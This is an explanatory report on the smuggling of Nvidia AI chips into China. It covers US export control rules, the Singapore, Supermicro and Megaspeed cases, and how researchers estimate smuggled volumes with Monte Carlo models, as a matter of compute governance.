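# AI chip smuggling to China: how much there is, how it is policed, and why compute governance researchers study it

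## What do the US chip controls forbid, and what counts as smuggling?

AI chip smuggling means moving advanced AI processors into China in breach of US export controls. Most of the chips come from Nvidia, a Californian company whose processors most AI developers use to train and run large models. The trade developed after October 2022, when the US government first required a licence to sell the most powerful of these chips to China. Few seriously dispute that it exists. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

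The chips matter because modern AI requires very large amounts of calculation. An AI chip carries out many simple operations at the same time, and a developer links thousands of them to train one large model. They are also hard to replace, because only a few companies can make them, as ABC News explained in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and because they depend on a fast kind of memory that is itself scarce. Washington's stated reason for keeping them from China is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, gives the fullest recent version of this reason in its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS argues that enough computing power would let a rival train and run models useful for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

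The controls are also the largest working example of compute governance, which means using rules on AI chips and computing power ("compute") to influence who can build advanced AI, and how. Chips are easier to control than algorithms, which anyone can copy for free, because chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories, and a government can count them and stop them at a border. Controlling chips only works if the government knows roughly where they are, so smuggling interests even researchers who have no particular view on trade with China.

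### The rules from 2022 to 2025

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China only if it exceeded limits on both its calculating speed and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with slower links between chips but much the same calculating speed. These chips were under the second limit, so Nvidia could sell them in China without a licence.

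In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on links. The main test became "total processing performance", or TPP, which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, well above the threshold of 4,800. A second test measured performance relative to the chip's area, which stopped designers from getting around the threshold by selling smaller chips in larger numbers. The A800 and H800 failed the new tests, so Nvidia could no longer sell them to China without a licence.

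The same round of rules also extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies buy for use abroad. From 17 November 2023, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a seller needed a licence whenever it knew that the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a data centre elsewhere.

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. Its TPP of about 2,400 was below the main threshold, but it kept very fast memory, which helps in running trained models. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. That April the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20, and legal sales stopped. The US lifted the restriction in July 2025, but Beijing restricted H20 imports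 and the legal trade did not resume.

### The H200, licensed and stuck

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This was a much bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20. A BIS rule of 13 January 2026 put the decision into effect. Under the rule, BIS would judge each licence application for such a chip on its merits instead of presuming that it would refuse.

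An applicant for a licence must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American users, and that total shipments to China will not exceed half of equivalent shipments to users in the US. The licence holder must document who will use the chips, restrict their resale and prevent unauthorised remote use. The chips must also pass through a US testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan to China, which allows the US to charge a 25% tariff. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can audit the conditions on use once the chips are in China, where American officials have little leverage.

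Deliveries to China started slowly, rose, and then stopped. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the quantity delivered so far was "trivial", although BIS had approved around 10 Chinese firms, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to the Reuters account in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

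The Chinese government may be part of the explanation. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because the government was withholding approval for large-scale imports (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Tang and Tran note that earlier in the year, Chinese regulators were reportedly making some approvals conditional on purchases of domestic chips and telling firms to buy foreign chips only when strictly necessary.

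The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips should be treated with caution. The $2.4 billion in sales that Kress counted would buy fewer than 100,000 chips at about $25,000 each, the price that Epoch AI's case data imply for an H100, and Kessler had called everything before mid-July trivial. Either most of the stockpile lies outside those sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

As of early December 2026, there is a legal way to sell the H200 to China, but few if any new chips are being shipped that way. The US still bars the sale to China of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200.

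### Third countries and rented chips

Two steps in 2026 dealt with chips that never enter China, or do not enter it at first. The earlier one clarified whether the 2023 requirement on Chinese-headquartered buyers still applied. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had folded that requirement into its new AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme. Exporters were then unsure whether the Malaysian branch of a Chinese AI company, to use an example from Quartz (2026), could buy top-end chips freely.

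On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the license requirement had been in force all along. BIS added that legitimate data centre operators need not stop using the chips they already had, "until further notice".

The second step, a rule in force since 19 November 2026, formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and adds a licence requirement for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers these countries likely places for diversion, the redirection of a chip from its declared buyer or country to a forbidden one. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller files reports. Before the rule took effect, an exporter could send H100s to a Malaysian company without asking BIS if the company was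 not Chinese-owned and the exporter did not know the chips were going on to China. The first leg of a smuggling route could therefore be lawful, or at least look lawful.

The rule also covers remote access, the use of chips over a network while they stay outside China. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that US controls generally permitted renting chips this way, with some restrictions on users and purposes. Since November, a seller has needed a licence to supply chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 each. Large AI developers train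 on tens of thousands of chips or more, so any serious training project on rented chips would cross the threshold.

The rule also covers data centres that start renting to Chinese firms after receiving their chips. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what a shopper or social media user sees next, are exempt. The legal status of older arrangements is less clear. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about them contestable. The rule could still change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

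These documents use "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier ones used "AI", because an executive order changed the official term. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) oddly credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing BIS's own rule.

### Where the line runs

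When researchers count smuggled chips, they mean chips physically moved into China. Epoch AI's estimates cover chips and servers brought into the country in violation of the controls, but not chips abroad that Chinese customers use remotely. The controls themselves apply to exports from the US, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers between two parties inside a foreign country. They also cover chips made in Taiwan with American technology. A sale between a Malaysian company and a Chinese one can therefore break US law even if neither has a presence in the US.

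The main cases stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Act | Under US law | Smuggling? |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping H200s to an approved Chinese buyer, with a licence | Legal | No |
| Sending B200s to China without a licence, directly or through a third country | Illegal | Yes |
| Selling H100s without a licence to a Chinese company's branch in Malaysia, where they stay | Illegal | No |
| Passing licensed H200s to an unapproved user inside China | Breach of the licence | No, since they entered legally |
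| Supplying chips to an overseas data centre that rents compute to Chinese firms | Legal below the threshold; above it, needs a licence | No |
| Selling smuggled chips inside China | Illegal for anyone who knows their history | The last stage of it |

US regulations forbid anyone, anywhere, to buy, sell, store or use a controlled item that they know was exported in violation of the rules. This covers the resale of smuggled chips inside China, but Chinese law has no matching ban, and Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there. A dealer in Shenzhen who stays in China therefore runs little risk and can advertise. Prosecution mostly threatens people who handle the chips earlier, in the US and in transit countries.

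Much also depends on what the seller knew. The November rule on data centres, like the 2023 rule on Chinese-headquartered buyers in its original form, applies to exporters with "knowledge". The regulations define this to include awareness of a high probability, and an exporter who deliberately avoids finding out can also count as knowing. But if a front company (a firm that buys in its own name to hide the real buyer) has truly deceived a seller, that seller is in a different legal position from the people who set up the company.

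BIS regulates the chips that go into a data centre, but only indirectly regulates renting out remote access to them. The House of Representatives has passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export control authority to cloud computing services themselves.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

Smugglers move many kinds of chip, and a plain count would treat an old A100 the same as a new B200. Researchers therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same 8-bit computing speed.

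Two cases in Epoch AI's data suggest that one B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. The first involves about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, and Epoch AI puts the total at about 141,000 H100e. If the other 40,000 chips count as one H100 each, the B200s account for the remaining 101,000. The second case involves 50,000 chips, 80% of them B200s, and its total of 111,000 H100e gives the same ratio. An A100 counts as a little under a third of an H100.

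The H100e unit measures only calculating speed. An H200 counts as one H100, although it has more and faster memory. An H20 counts as only about 0.15, but its memory is faster than an H100's and it runs finished models better than that number suggests. H100e is a reasonable guide for training large models, where calculating speed matters most. Researchers can also use it to compare legal and illegal flows. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would equal 600,000 H100e, slightly less than Epoch AI's central estimate of a total of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through the end of 2025.

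## How do restricted chips reach China?

An AI chip changes hands several times before anyone trains a model on it. Nvidia designs the chip, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. Nvidia then sells most of its data-centre chips to server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus, which mount them, usually eight to a machine, alongside ordinary processors, memory and cooling. The server makers sell some machines directly to the companies that will run them and others to distributors, which supply smaller resellers. The resellers' customers include universities, start-ups and small cloud firms.

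Smugglers usually buy from server makers or from sellers further down the supply chain. Nvidia has relatively few direct customers, so a large order from an unknown company would stand out. Server makers have many more customers and often know the final user only from the buyer's declaration. In the largest known cases, investigators allege or suspect much the same lie: that the company named on the order would keep the servers.

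Nvidia's sales figures are a poor guide to where its chips go. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* reported that sales to Singapore, a city with few end users, had more than doubled since the first controls and made up nearly 18% of Nvidia's total. But Tan See Leng, then a Singaporean trade minister, told parliament in February 2025 that products physically delivered to Singapore came to less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Companies in Singapore paid for the rest of the Singapore sales without importing the products. Both figures can be right, since a regional head office often buys servers for sites in other countries. It is less clear whether Tan's 1% includes the servers most relevant to smuggling, which are those that only pass through Singapore.

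### The usual method

A smuggler first needs a company outside China, often in Southeast Asia, that can plausibly buy AI servers. It may be a shell company or a working technology firm with other customers. The company tells the supplier that it will use the servers itself or rent out their computing power. Before the November 2026 rule, the supplier often needed no licence for such a sale and only had to believe the buyer's stated purpose.

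After delivery, smugglers repack the servers with false labels or none and send them by ordinary freight to Hong Kong or the mainland. They also falsify the export papers to get the servers past customs. A source familiar with the practice told The Economist that the goods often pass through several jurisdictions and front companies to obscure their origin. Smuggling the servers takes no special equipment, because an eight-chip server fits on a pallet and looks much like any other server from the outside.

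Extra companies in the chain hide the route, and they also help each firm when liability depends on what it knew. With three or four firms between the server maker and the Chinese customer, each can say that it knew only the next one.

The Information, a technology news outlet, reported an early case in 2024 in which smugglers used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 H100s, enough for 300 eight-chip servers. The evidence is a news report rather than a criminal charge, so the details have been tested less than those in the cases below. The quantity is still believable because later cases involve the same kind of buyer and far more chips.

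### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore began investigating after an anonymous tip-off about servers that might contain Nvidia chips. According to preliminary findings, Dell and Supermicro servers had gone to companies in Singapore and then on to Malaysia (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). The authorities said the servers most likely contained items under US export control. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud.

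The case has grown since then. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) reports that police looked into 22 individuals and companies. The main allegations concern three related companies called the Aperia Group. Chief executive Alan Wei, finance chief Jenny Lim and head of sales Aaron Woon allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. They allegedly did so between November 2023 and February 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026).

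A fourth defendant, the Chinese national Li Ming, controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. Li allegedly told Supermicro in November 2023 that the company would hold the servers it bought and lease them to others.

Prosecutors say that Wei bought a house for about S$55 million (roughly US$43 million) and that about S$38 million of that money came from crime. The police have barred its sale.

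On 13 November 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, who was an officer of two other companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. AsiaOne reported that the two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Prosecutors treat the servers as the proceeds of Aperia's alleged fraud, so Shi faces 41 charges of consenting to money laundering by the two companies, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). If the allegations are true, Aperia, the self-declared end user, was selling some of the servers on to other firms, which is consistent with the general method.

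Press reports from 2025 put the value of the case at $390 million, but the police statement of July 2026 gives no total. The 917 servers would contain about 7,300 chips if each held eight. Those chips would cost about $180 million at $25,000 each, the price used earlier for an H100. So either the servers cost much more than that, or the 917 are only part of the trade.

The fraud charges do not depend on whether the servers reached China. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains that Singapore does not enforce export controls that other countries impose unilaterally. Prosecutors there can still charge someone with lying to a supplier, which is a crime in Singapore wherever the goods end up. Convictions would establish that the buyers deceived the server makers, but would not by themselves show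 that anyone smuggled chips.

There was no verdict as of mid-November 2026. Wei pleaded not guilty in July, according to *Сінгапур висунув нові звинувачення у справі про шахрайство з чіпами Nvidia* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg report. Lim and Woon had not indicated how they would plead. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or the three server makers of wrongdoing.

### The Supermicro indictment

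In the Singapore case, outsiders allegedly deceived the server makers. In March 2026, US prosecutors alleged that people inside a server maker had helped with another scheme. They charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom the prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro has responded to the case publicly and cut ties with all three.

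The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers in that company's name. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, and then to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives wrote false records to persuade Supermicro's compliance staff that Company-1 was the end user.

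Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department specifically says that the group diverted at least $510 million worth of them to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At roughly $30,000 a chip, including the rest of the server, that is about 17,000 chips in about three weeks. Prosecutors plainly believe that much more of the $2.5 billion went the same way, but they have not published a figure. News reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of what went to China.

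The group allegedly used thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical copies, to hide the scheme from two inspections that relied on someone looking at boxes and serial numbers. When Supermicro audited Company-1 in August 2025, the defendants filled the storage sites with dummies because the real machines had already left for China. They later reused some of the dummies for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Before that visit, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them onto the dummies and their boxes, and warehouse surveillance cameras recorded them. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the indictment dates this to December 2025 and also accuses Sun of lying to the Commerce officer.

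On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and the court will sentence Sun in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The plea establishes that a conspiracy existed and that Sun took part, but not who else did.

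Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The trial will start in March 2027 instead of November 2026 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Liaw's lawyer had disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. Chang had not appeared in court as of October. Supermicro is not a defendant and says that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. That statement does not cover Liaw, who sat on the board until this year.

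In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents to hide illegal exports of AI servers to China. The nine include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which relays an Ars Technica report. The servers contained B300s, a newer Blackwell chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. The US indictment lists B200s, H100s and H200s, so the two cases may concern different shipments. If the Taiwanese charges are true, employees of both Nvidia and Supermicro helped the smugglers.

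### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company incorporated in Singapore with offices in Johor, Malaysia, is the largest of the four cases by import value and the least settled. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that traces illicit trade through public records, cites reports by Bloomberg and the New York Times that Megaspeed is the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. C4ADS puts the company's imports at $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025 and says its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

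US and Singaporean officials suspect that some of this hardware was sent on beyond its declared destination. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia makes), while Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000. The import figure fits the trade data, since $4.6 billion divided by 136,000 is about $34,000 per GPU, a reasonable price for a mix of older and newer chips with their servers. Nvidia's count is harder for outsiders to check. A chip missing from Nvidia's list could be in China, but it could also be in a warehouse or at a site Nvidia had not visited.

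The two Epoch AI cases used earlier to work out the value of a B200 may be the 50,000-chip gap and the Supermicro servers. One case involves 50,000 chips and the other about 80,000, which is about how many chips $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers would contain. If so, the gap and the servers account for about 250,000 of the almost 300,000 H100e that Epoch AI counts as allegedly diverted or missing by the end of 2025.

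The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). By then, most of the period covered by the $4.6 billion figure had passed.

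Singapore's police began investigating in February 2025 as part of a wider inquiry into server purchases. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, the companies under investigation bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia without putting them on the Singapore market. The police wanted to know whether the servers then went somewhere other than the companies had declared.

The US and Singaporean governments were slow to share information. Singapore learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only on 24 June 2025, when BIS officials arrived for a voluntary check of whether the chips were where the company said they were. Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, was present. The police interviewed Huang the same day and impounded Huang's passport.

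To trace the servers, the police needed records from the countries they had come from and gone to, and especially from Supermicro, a supplier. The ministry says that Supermicro cooperated only to a limited extent. Singapore asked the US authorities for help in July 2025 and has repeated the request several times since September 2025, with little result.

In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role at the company. They issued a warning, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

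The US Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation into Megaspeed's chip sales, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reported on 17 November. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accuses the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite warnings from other agencies. She says Commerce suspended its administrative inquiry after the Justice Department asked for the case. Malaysia is also investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported AI hardware it had imported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

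The official statements of mid-November 2026 describe open investigations and mention no charges against Megaspeed. The company said on 12 November that it had cooperated with BIS inspections and hired a US law firm to review its compliance with export controls. It has also announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted GPUs. A credible audit could do more to settle the question of the 50,000 chips than anything published so far, if outsiders can check the result against the physical chips.

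Nvidia did not immediately comment when the US agencies described the case on 16 November. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the company had complied with export controls. At the same hearing, a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia or Huang (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

Much of the recent attention has gone to reports of a relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, whom some US officials suspect of ties to Chinese espionage. These reports have little bearing on where the servers are. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after the reports and returned as chief executive on 23 November. He disputes that she is a Chinese asset, and the Singaporean ministry says that its police did not investigate her for espionage.

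### Small shipments and university purchases

Besides the billion-dollar schemes, there is a much smaller trade, some of which appears in public documents. In September 2026 C4ADS published a search of Southeast Asian trade data and Chinese government records. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips in the trade data. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total and passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

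The average shipment was therefore worth about $270,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. This business differs from the one in the Supermicro indictment because a dealer who sends one machine at a time can use a small trading firm and does not need a convincing data centre or an ally inside the manufacturer. India is also on the list, but it is not among the five countries for which BIS added a licence requirement in November 2026. Tighter rules in Malaysia could push more of the small trade to India.

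Chinese government records show that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, though not how the chips entered China. The chips were part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars, which went through companies without credentials. According to C4ADS, most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. The chips cost $1.7 million in total, or about $30,000 each, which is not far above the $25,000 that an H100 cost elsewhere. A large mark-up would suggest that smuggled chips were scarce, but there is little sign of one in these records, though the sample is small and the exact models are unknown.

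C4ADS writes that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because it counted only chips named in the documents and had just six months of government records. This must be right, because the 50 shipments contained only about 450 chips, assuming $30,000 a chip, while the Supermicro defendants allegedly diverted nearly 40 times as much by value in about three weeks. Public records can reveal routes and types of buyer, but very little about the total volume.

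### Who ends up in court

The US prosecutions have a common feature, which is that each began with someone in the United States or with an American company's goods and staff. Apart from the Supermicro case, the main examples are these:

- Prosecutors in Florida charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States, with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China illegally, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*.
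- In March 2026 prosecutors charged a Chinese national and two US citizens with trying to obtain millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand, as described in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.
- Around the start of October 2026, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China, as Constantin reported.

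Apart from the Supermicro executives, the people accused of selling the chips are mostly middlemen. The server makers and chip companies appear as deceived suppliers or as employers of the accused, not as defendants.

It is less clear who usually detects the smuggling. An anonymous informant started the Singapore case, and the Commerce Department says its own monitoring led to the Megaspeed investigation. In announcing the Supermicro case, the Justice Department did not say what first drew its attention. Supermicro audited Company-1 in August 2025, but the dummy servers were there to deceive the auditors, and the $510 million of servers from that spring had already been gone for about three months. No public evidence shows that a server maker's routine checks exposed any of these three schemes.

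A smuggling chain with no American link can still break US law, but it is much less likely to reach a US court, because prosecutors need evidence and a defendant they can arrest. The evidence may be invoices and shipping records in Malaysia or Hong Kong, and the suspects can stay in countries that will not extradite them. Even in the Supermicro case, prosecutors charged only the two company insiders and their fixer. The Justice Department describes Company-1's executives and another broker as participants but does not name them. When it announced the case, it had arrested two of the three defendants and called the third, Chang, a fugitive.

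Transit countries could prosecute smuggling chains themselves, and Singapore and Taiwan have begun to. But Singapore has to rely on fraud law, and its Megaspeed inquiry was hampered because the supplier's records were in the United States and the remaining suspects were abroad. The court record therefore overrepresents schemes that touched the United States. Schemes that ran entirely through Asian server makers, distributors and dealers could be common and still rarely appear in American courts.

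## How are the estimates of smuggled chips made?

For the three main public estimates, researchers split the trade into parts they know something about, such as the number of dealers in China and the number of chips each one sells. They put a range on each part and use a computer to combine the ranges into an estimate. They can't find the total by adding up court cases, because most smuggling probably never reaches a court. The two later estimates reuse parts of the earliest, so guesses from June 2025 still affect the numbers people quote in late 2026.

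### The forecasts of 2023

The method began as a forecast. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) estimated that smugglers could bring 5,500 controlled chips into China in 2025 if groups linked to China tried to do it on a large scale and nobody took new measures to stop them. They were 95% confident that the number was between 150 and 200,000, and they put the chance of more than 25,000 at about one in five. For comparison, a leading AI developer at the time had tens of thousands of chips. Grunewald and Aird thought smuggling in 2023 was tiny, probably hundreds of chips.

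Grunewald and Aird had very few smuggling cases to study, so they based their estimates on two imagined scenarios. In one, shell companies place small orders with the 21 distributors that Nvidia listed in ten likely transit countries. They assumed that 60% of the distributors would sell to such companies, that the number of distributors would grow 1.7-fold by 2025, that three shell companies would buy from each distributor, and that each shell company would buy 100 chips a year. In the other scenario, smugglers run about two real cloud companies, each of which buys 8,000 chips a year and sends 80% of them to China. Both scenarios assume that about 2% of the chips are lost on the way.

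Multiplying the central values gives about 12,500 chips for the cloud companies, close to the published 14,000. For the small orders it gives about 6,300, four times the published 1,500, and the listed assumptions do not explain the difference. The overall forecast of 5,500 lies between the published figures for the two scenarios. It partly reflects Grunewald and Aird's general feeling that large-scale smuggling would be harder than it looked on paper.

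Later in October 2023, Grunewald and Tim Fist published a shorter analysis, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It estimated that smugglers would bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, again on the condition that they tried. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist recalled this forecast as a 50% chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. By then they believed the real number was about 11 times that.

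### How a Monte Carlo simulation works

The forecasts and all the later estimates use Monte Carlo simulation, a way of multiplying quantities that nobody knows exactly. Suppose that China has between 38 and 150 dealers in banned chips, and that each sells between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. A computer picks a random number from each range, multiplies the two and records the result, then repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result when all the results are sorted by size. The 90% interval is the range left after dropping the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.

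The computer treats some values in a range as more likely than others. For wide ranges, researchers often use a lognormal distribution, in which the true value is as likely to be less than half the middle value as more than twice it. The middle value is the geometric midpoint, the square root of the product of the low and high ends. For a range of 17 to 1,000, this is about 130, whereas the ordinary midpoint is about 508.

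The average of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median because a few very large values pull it up. This difference probably adds a couple of hundred thousand H100e to one half of Epoch AI's estimate, as a calculation below illustrates.

A simulation only calculates what follows from the ranges, so it adds no evidence. If China really has 500 dealers, running more rounds will not show that.

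### Counting sellers and cloud companies

By 2025 there was more evidence, because journalists had found and interviewed dealers in China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates how many chips smugglers brought into China in 2024. It models two pathways, which resemble the two scenarios of 2023.

The first pathway is the trade in small lots, in which shell companies buy chips from resellers in third countries and vendors in China sell them on. In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal found about 70 sellers and was in direct contact with 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist searched Chinese websites and found a similar number. Some of these sellers may have had no chips to sell or may have run several storefronts, while others may never have advertised. Grunewald and Fist therefore allowed for half or double the number, which gave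 a 90% interval of 38 to 150 vendors. They assumed each vendor sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month.

The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75.5 vendors and 130.4 chips, so a rough version of pathway one is:

75.5 vendors × 130.4 chips × 12 months ≈ 118,000 chips

This is only an illustration, since the actual model draws from both full ranges. But it is already close to the published median for all smuggling in 2024, about 140,000.

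Most of the uncertainty comes from the sales figure. The low end of Grunewald and Fist's range, 17 chips a month per vendor, is about 200 a year, which is roughly the average in the news reports they collected. If every vendor had sold that amount, 75 vendors would have sold only 15,000 chips in 2024.

Grunewald and Fist gave a much higher figure because some reports described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and others monthly orders in the hundreds. They also point out that journalists are more likely to hear about large orders, so the typical vendor probably sells less than these examples suggest. Whether the total is closer to 15,000 or 118,000 chips therefore depends on how many vendors are large, and nobody has counted them.

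Sales per vendor also explain most of the increase from the 2023 forecast. The forecast's small-order scenario had about 64 shell companies (21 × 0.6 × 1.7 × 3), close to the 75 vendors in the 2025 model. But each shell company bought only 100 chips a year, while the typical vendor in the 2025 model sells almost 1,600.

As supporting evidence, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese platforms for H100s and H200s in December 2024. They found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers said how much stock they had, the average was about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a card listing. Applying these averages to all the listings gives about 98,000 chips (57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400).

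That total is uncertain because only one of the three platforms sometimes gave quantities, and some of the listings were probably fake. It also covers chips listed for sale at one moment, while the model estimates how many were smuggled over a year. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as proof that a market exists.

In the second pathway, small cloud companies in Southeast Asia buy chips in bulk directly from server makers or chip makers, keep some as cover and send the rest to China. Grunewald and Fist counted roughly ten suitable cloud providers in each of Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. They assumed that at most a quarter of these providers would take part, which gives a range of one to ten front companies.

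In the model, each front company buys between 10,000 and 100,000 chips a year and diverts between 40% and 99% of them. Purchases are capped at 100,000 because orders of around that size by the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba had made the news, and a smuggler would want to avoid that. With geometric midpoints, pathway two comes to about 3.2 front companies × 31,600 chips each × 0.63 diverted, or roughly 63,000 chips.

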